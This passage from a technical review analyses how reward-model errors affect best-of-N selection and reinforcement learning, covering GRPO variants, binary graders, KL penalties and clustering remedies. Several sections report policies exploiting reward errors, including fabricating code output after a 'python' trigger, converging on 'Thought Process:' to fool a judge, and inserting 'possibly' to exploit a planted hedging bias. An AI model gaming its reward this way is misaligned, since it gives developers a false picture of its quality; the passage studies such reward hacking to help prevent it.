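These results are weak evidence for heavy tails. Four of the six reward models ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not. Gaussian errors with a negative ρ would also make selection harmful from the start, so heavy tails aren't needed to explain these four cases. Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise followed by a fall.

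Kwa and colleagues also examined Starling 7B, and its scores for ordinary chat text looked approximately normal to them. On MBPP+, however, the programs it scored highest were much worse than the average ones, so a normal-looking histogram on one kind of text gives little assurance that picking the highest-scoring outputs will work on another.

The errors also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus's tail excess was +13.0 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between language models. The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include documentation, but less likely to contain examples or tests. This pattern fits a reward model that scores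 code by its polish, but it does not prove that polish caused the high scores.

Changing the input format could also produce a failure. In the maths tests described earlier, accuracy showed no clear decline when the reward models saw both question and answer. But when Gui and colleagues gave a Tulu reward model only the answers, formatted as if a user had written them, accuracy on the harder problems peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256. There was no clear decline when they hid the question but still presented the answer as the language model's, so the missing question alone cannot explain the failure.

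Gui and colleagues then tested whether the tail excess predicts where a limit on N would help. They split each pairing's prompts in two, chose a limit on one half and measured the gain on the other, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly helped in 9 of the 130 tests. The tail excess separated these from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, but ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, did worse than chance at 0.355.

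So a developer who already measures ranking accuracy on the task in question would have found most of these failures. In simulations with unequal spreads, ranking accuracy can miss a failure, but the real data contained no clear example of a failure with high ranking accuracy. A pool of 32 responses also cannot reveal failures that begin at N above 32.

### More cautious selection

The simplest remedy is to limit N where larger values reduce accuracy on labelled responses. In the six pairings with a negative tail excess, Gui and colleagues' limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using N = 32. Picking randomly from all 32 responses, with higher-ranked responses more likely to be picked, raised accuracy by the same amount.

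Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a similar method, HedgeTune. It uses a sample of responses with known true rewards to find the N at which one more response stops helping. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks each response with probability proportional to an exponential function of its score. In a simulation where the scores were misleading only among the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

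HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that responses are good if their scores lie between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good response is 93% with N = 6, falls to 10% with N = 1,000 and rises to almost 100% with N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues' version avoids the problem by counting the turns in g.

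Pessimistic methods reduce the influence of extreme scores instead of limiting N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the reward model has a small average squared error on ordinary responses. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 could mean that 1% of responses have an error of 1 and the rest have none. A sample of 100 responses would then include at least one of the badly scored ones 63% of the time. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the loss from best-of-N selection grows with the square root of N. Its alternative method gives each response a probability that rises only linearly with its score above a cutoff, and the method's performance guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The developer still has to choose how cautious to be, and the best choice depends on the size of the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

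A fixed level of caution can waste good samples when the scores are reliable. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore sets the level for each prompt, moving from the exponential rule towards the linear one when the highest scores suggest a heavy tail. In tests on maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, the method avoided the declines of best-of-N selection and achieved higher true rewards than the linear rule alone.

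The method needs no labels, but its "heavy tail" has a different meaning. Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many scores are close to 1. A prompt with many excellent answers could therefore look the same as one with many overrated answers. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses.

Yu and colleagues try to identify the suspicious responses directly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract a penalty from a response's score when the prediction is poor. On GSM8K with N = 512, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the score reached 80.3%, so the score contributed little. On the difficult reasoning tasks, using the score lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%, even when combined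 with the penalty.

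## Training a policy on a noisy reward

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the language model, so an error that raises one response's score can make similar responses more common in the next batch. This depends on whether a response gets the same error each time the reward model scores it.

### Fresh noise and fixed errors

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response y and moves the policy's weights in the direction

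r(y)·∇log π(y)

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of producing y, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The average of these steps over many responses points in a direction that raises the expected score.

Suppose that each scoring adds a fresh random error ξ that has mean zero and is independent of the response y. The error adds ξ·∇log π(y) to the policy update, and this term averages to zero because the average of the product is the product of the averages. The errors therefore make individual updates more erratic but do not change their average direction. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues prove this in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) for tasks with any fixed number of steps, and show that the extra variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of sampled attempts.

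A fixed error η(y) behaves differently. Its average contribution to the step is

E[η(y)·∇log π(y)] = ∇E[η(y)]

which is the direction that raises the average error. As Timor and colleagues show, sampling more responses reduces the variance of the estimated gradient but leaves this term in place.

The term can be large even if the average error is zero. For example, suppose a policy uses each of two equally good wordings half the time, and the reward model overrates the first by 2 points and underrates the second by 2. The average error is zero, but it rises as soon as the policy uses the first wording more often. Training therefore pushes the policy toward that wording, and the average score eventually rises by 2 points with no change in quality. If the reward model instead added or subtracted 2 points at random each time it scored a response, neither wording would have a lasting advantage.

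The main objection to calling η noise is that a trained reward model's error is fixed in this sense. The Gaussian distribution describes the errors on the current policy's responses, and training moves the policy toward the responses with the largest positive errors.

Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy then multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With Gaussian errors, this multiplies the odds of a good response by e^(s/β) and raises the average error by σ²/β, which is the part of the score increase that comes from error.

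In the earlier example, bad answers average −20, good ones average −10 and the error spread is 5. If half of the answers are good and β is 10, training raises the share of good answers to 73%, which adds 2.3 points to the average score. It also raises the average error by 2.5 points, so more than half of the total improvement in score comes from error. If the trained policy's answers were rescored with fresh errors of the same size, the improvement would be only 2.3 points.

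Even so, quality never falls in this calculation. The idealised policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, so weakening the penalty always raises the odds of a good answer. Training a real network changes the probabilities of many responses at once, and a change that raises the score may also make the answers worse.

### Standardised scores

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is also the algorithm in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt and standardises their scores:

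A_i = (r_i − average score)/(standard deviation of the scores)

The algorithm makes responses with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In the two-level Gaussian model, subtracting the average cancels the offset d. If a share p of the responses is good, utility contributes s²p(1 − p) to the variance of the scores and error contributes σ². For a large group, the expected gap between the standardised scores of good and bad responses is therefore

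s/√(σ² + s²p(1 − p)) = ρ/√(1 + ρ²p(1 − p))

Error accounts for a share 1/(1 + ρ²p(1 − p)) of the variance in the standardised scores.

| Share of good responses | Gap, ρ = 2 | Variance from error, ρ = 2 | Gap, ρ = 4 | Variance from error, ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 50% | 1.79 | 20% |
| 75% | 1.51 | 57% | 2.00 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.71 | 74% | 2.56 | 41% |
| 99% | 1.96 | 96% | 3.72 | 86% |
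| 100% | – | 100% | – | 100% |

The gap widens as the policy improves, but bad responses become so rare that most of the variation is between good ones. A reward model with a constant ratio of 4 therefore supplies mostly signal early in training and mostly error near the end. The shares of variance are the same when p is 10% as when it is 90%, so very hard prompts have the same problem.

These figures are averages over large groups. Developers often use small ones, and when 90% of responses are good, 43% of groups of eight contain no bad response. Groups in which every response gets the same reward provide no gradient. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that when groups are small and rewards are binary, leaving out such groups biases the estimated advantages in the others. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

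### Groups of equally good responses

When every response in a group is equally good, the standardised scores consist only of error, and reducing σ does not make them smaller. ArmoRM's scores for the six Wimbledon champions range only from 0.031 to 0.084. After standardisation, Djokovic gets +1.45, Halep +1.00, Strýcová −0.17, Hsieh −0.44, Farah −0.89 and Cabal −0.94. Dividing the original scores by a thousand before standardising them would not change these values.

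*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems, notes that the squares of the standardised scores add up to G − 1 in every group of G responses whose scores are not all equal. If seven of eight responses have the same score and the eighth is higher by the smallest possible step, the eighth gets a standardised score of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if the eighth were the only correct answer.

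One remedy is to subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as true utility plus noise and concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments, skipping the division improved results with such noisy rewards and made little difference on maths problems with exact binary rewards.

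In the Gaussian model, this makes the useless updates smaller but does not eliminate them. Without the division, the scores in an all-good group have a spread of σ, while those in a half-good group have a spread of σ√(1 + ρ²/4). The all-good group's spread is thus 71% of the half-good group's if ρ is 2, and 45% if ρ is 4.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the main variants as different treatments of the group's standard deviation. DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. This works well with binary rewards, but with continuous scores DAPO would keep all six champions and train on the differences between them. Coarser scores create exact ties, and a group whose responses all tie has no effect on the policy.

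### Binary graders

For tasks such as programming, developers often replace the reward model with a grader that gives each response a 1 or a 0. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good responses that get a 1, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones that do. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise the grader by Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR

which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. They show that the expected gap in standardised reward between good and bad responses is

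J/σ(p)

Here σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards, not the error spread σ. If p is the share of good responses, a share q = FPR + J·p of all responses gets a reward of 1, so σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

This formula shows how thresholding a Gaussian reward model's scores would affect GRPO. The midpoint threshold described earlier has a TPR of Φ(ρ/2) and an FPR of 1 − Φ(ρ/2), so J = 2Φ(ρ/2) − 1. If half of the responses are good, σ(p) is one half and the gap is 4Φ(ρ/2) − 2. The table compares the two gaps, using a new calculation that combines this result with the Gaussian formula.

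| ρ | Gap with raw scores | Gap with thresholded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 2.4 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.91 |

Thresholding narrows the gap when ρ is below about 2.4 and widens it when ρ is higher. Below that point, losing information about which responses are good outweighs the benefit of removing variation within each class. The change in the gap is modest in both cases.

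Thresholding matters more when every response is good. If ρ is 4, all eight responses in a group score above the midpoint threshold 83% of the time, and the policy correctly learns nothing. If ρ is 2, this happens only 25% of the time. In many of the other groups, a single good response falls below the threshold and gets a standardised score of −2.47.

### Whether random errors change the outcome

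Rad and colleagues use the gap to predict how the share of bad responses, b, changes during training:

db/dt = −(learning rate)·(J/σ(p))·b²(1 − b)²

If J is positive, the share of bad responses, b, shrinks toward zero, and if J is negative, b grows until bad responses take over. As long as J stays positive, noise therefore affects the speed of learning but not where it ends, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". False negatives slow the final stage considerably. Without them, b eventually falls as 1/t², but with any constant rate of false negatives it falls only as 1/t.

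They trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs and flipped some of the rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training stops after a limited time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that runs with a J of 0.3 in this experiment reached an accuracy of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

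El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach what seems to be the opposite conclusion. They prove that random flips lead to a strictly lower final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty. Apart from a small stabilising constant, their equation for the final share of good responses is

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₀) + J/(β·σ(p))

where p₀ is the original model's share. The penalty stops training at the point where the advantage of good responses no longer justifies moving further from the original model. Noise reduces that advantage, so training stops earlier.

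How much earlier depends on β. If p₀ is 50% and β is 1, solving the equation gives a final accuracy close to 100% with a perfect grader and 78% with one that mislabels 20% of each class. If β is 0.05 instead, both accuracies are above 99.99%. The theorem is correct, but it predicts a meaningful loss of accuracy only when the penalty is strong.

In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random reward flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that the runs had a fixed length and omitted clipping, a common limit on the size of each update, and that restoring clipping raised one noisy result by about 6 points. The larger losses may therefore partly reflect slow or unstable learning rather than a lower eventual accuracy. Other results in the survey show more tolerance of flips. A Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped reached 72.0%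 on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips, although a Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%.

### Errors that a policy can find

Random flips resemble fresh noise because a policy cannot learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random flips with systematic errors, which depend on the response. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a perfect grader, then repeated the training with graders that made specific mistakes.

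Moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect grader. When the grader accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off and finished at 64.3%. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%.

The two words had different effects because the policy learned a different behaviour with each. The policy that learned to say "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while the one that learned "python" wrote code and then made up the output because it couldn't run the code. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true standardised rewards of responses that contain a trigger. Common triggers tended to cause a collapse if this average was negative and a plateau if it was positive.

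Youden's index (J) could not have predicted the collapse. Both graders accepted every correct answer, so their true positive rate was 1 and J could not be negative. Under the two-class theory, learning could therefore slow down or stop, but not reverse. The theory fails here because it treats all bad responses alike, while the grader rewarded one kind every time.

A grader that makes fewer errors can still lead to worse training results. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted them on only one side of the right answer, its error rate was lower at the start but the results were worse, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

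Policies have also found reward errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that was easily fooled by phrases that introduce reasoning. When a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The survey concludes that a policy's ability to find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. It also notes that group-based algorithms have no theory of such errors comparable to Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors.

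The ratio ρ also doesn't reflect where the errors come from. One reward model's errors might come from thousands of unrelated details of wording, and another's from a handful of stock phrases. If the errors have the same spread on the original policy's responses, ρ is the same for both, but the second reward model is much easier to exploit.

### Reward variance and where it comes from

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one if it gives the policy's likely responses similar scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that when the variance of these scores is low, the gradient is small and learning is slow. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

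The paper's main experiment used ArmoRM as the true reward and five trained reward models as imperfect substitutes. It also tested a version of ArmoRM that kept the same rankings but put the scores closer together. This version had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models, and training on it improved the true reward much more slowly. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of reward variance and a broader accuracy measure had the highest correlation, 0.94.

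Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters. Differences in score between good and bad responses help the policy, while differences between equally good ones mislead it. In the two-level Gaussian model, a developer could raise the variance, s²p(1 − p) + σ², by increasing either the signal gap s or the error spread σ. Suppose half of the responses are good (p = 0.5). A reward model with a gap of 10 and a spread of 5 has a variance of 50. One with a gap of 5 and a spread of 6.6 has about the same variance, but its pairwise accuracy is 70% instead of 92%, and its standardised gap is half as wide.

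The evidence in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* is compatible with this reply. Among the five trained models, those with more variance also ranked the policy's own responses more accurately, so their extra variance probably included extra signal. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. The true reward did not rise to match, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

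The main experiments used RLOO, which does not divide scores by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so shrinking all of a prompt's scores by the same factor has no effect on the policy, and a low variance caused only by the scale of the scores does not slow learning.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) use reward variance to choose training prompts for AI agents. They sample several attempts at each prompt and train only on the prompts whose rewards vary most, reasoning that the others provide little signal. This improved results on planning, maths, web navigation and programming. When rewards reflect actual success, high variance usually means that some attempts succeeded and others failed. With a learned reward model, the same filter could favour prompts where the model's errors are largest.

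### A planted preference for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether policies exploit a known error by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the reward models described earlier, in which they had planted a preference for hedged language. Either 10% or 20% of the preference labels favored words such as "possibly" and "maybe" instead of correctness. They did three runs in each setting.

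Policies trained on raw scores first improved at following instructions and then got worse. In the 20% setting, they hedged heavily at the expense of the task. One policy answered a riddle with a casino, "possibly a nightclub", and by step 112 it was inserting "possibly" throughout its answer. Performance also declined in the 10% setting, but without such obvious hedging.

Reward clustering, which merges similar scores, reduced the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well in the 10% setting but failed badly in the 20% setting. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that once hedging carries enough weight, clipping removes some of the reward for correctness instead.

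A hedged answer can still be correct, so a policy that could adjust each response separately would learn to be both correct and hesitant. The decline shows that in real policies, learning to hedge also affects correctness. The experimental setup also favours clustering, because the planted preference was weaker than the preference for correct answers. Merging similar scores would not remove an error as large as the signal gap.

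### Results with public reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained the same Llama model with four public reward models, using raw scores in some runs and clustered scores in others. They used two strengths of KL penalty, three random seeds per setting and groups of eight responses. They tested the policies on instruction-following and two sets of maths problems, which gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was better in 10 of them and made no clear difference in the other 14.

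The table shows average accuracy on MATH, the harder of the two maths sets, with the standard deviation across seeds. The original Llama model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
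| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Viswanathan and colleagues count a difference only if it exceeds one standard deviation, which seems to mean that the ranges in the table must not overlap. If clustering had no effect and results were normally distributed across seeds, about 4% of comparisons would meet this criterion in each direction, or roughly one gain and one loss among 24. Ten gains and no losses are therefore good evidence of a benefit. But the 24 comparisons come from only eight pairs of training settings, each compared on the same three tests.

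A result of "no clear difference" can also include a large drop in average accuracy. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, clustering lowered average accuracy on MATH from 51.6% to 33.4%. This did not count as a loss because one of the three runs failed, which made the standard deviation very large. The failed policy answered the example questions in its prompt instead of the question it was asked. Viswanathan and colleagues note that policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way.

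Clustering helped most with reward models whose raw scores had damaged the policy. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores lowered accuracy on MATH to about 20%. Clustering prevented most of this decline, but the resulting policies were still worse than the original model. With GRM, clustering raised accuracy by 6.4 points under the weaker penalty and by only 0.5 under the stronger one. Strengthening the penalty without clustering, a simpler safeguard, raised accuracy more, by 9 points.

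All of these runs used the same base model and the same algorithm, GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes small errors among equally good responses unusually harmful, so clustering may help less with algorithms that skip this step.
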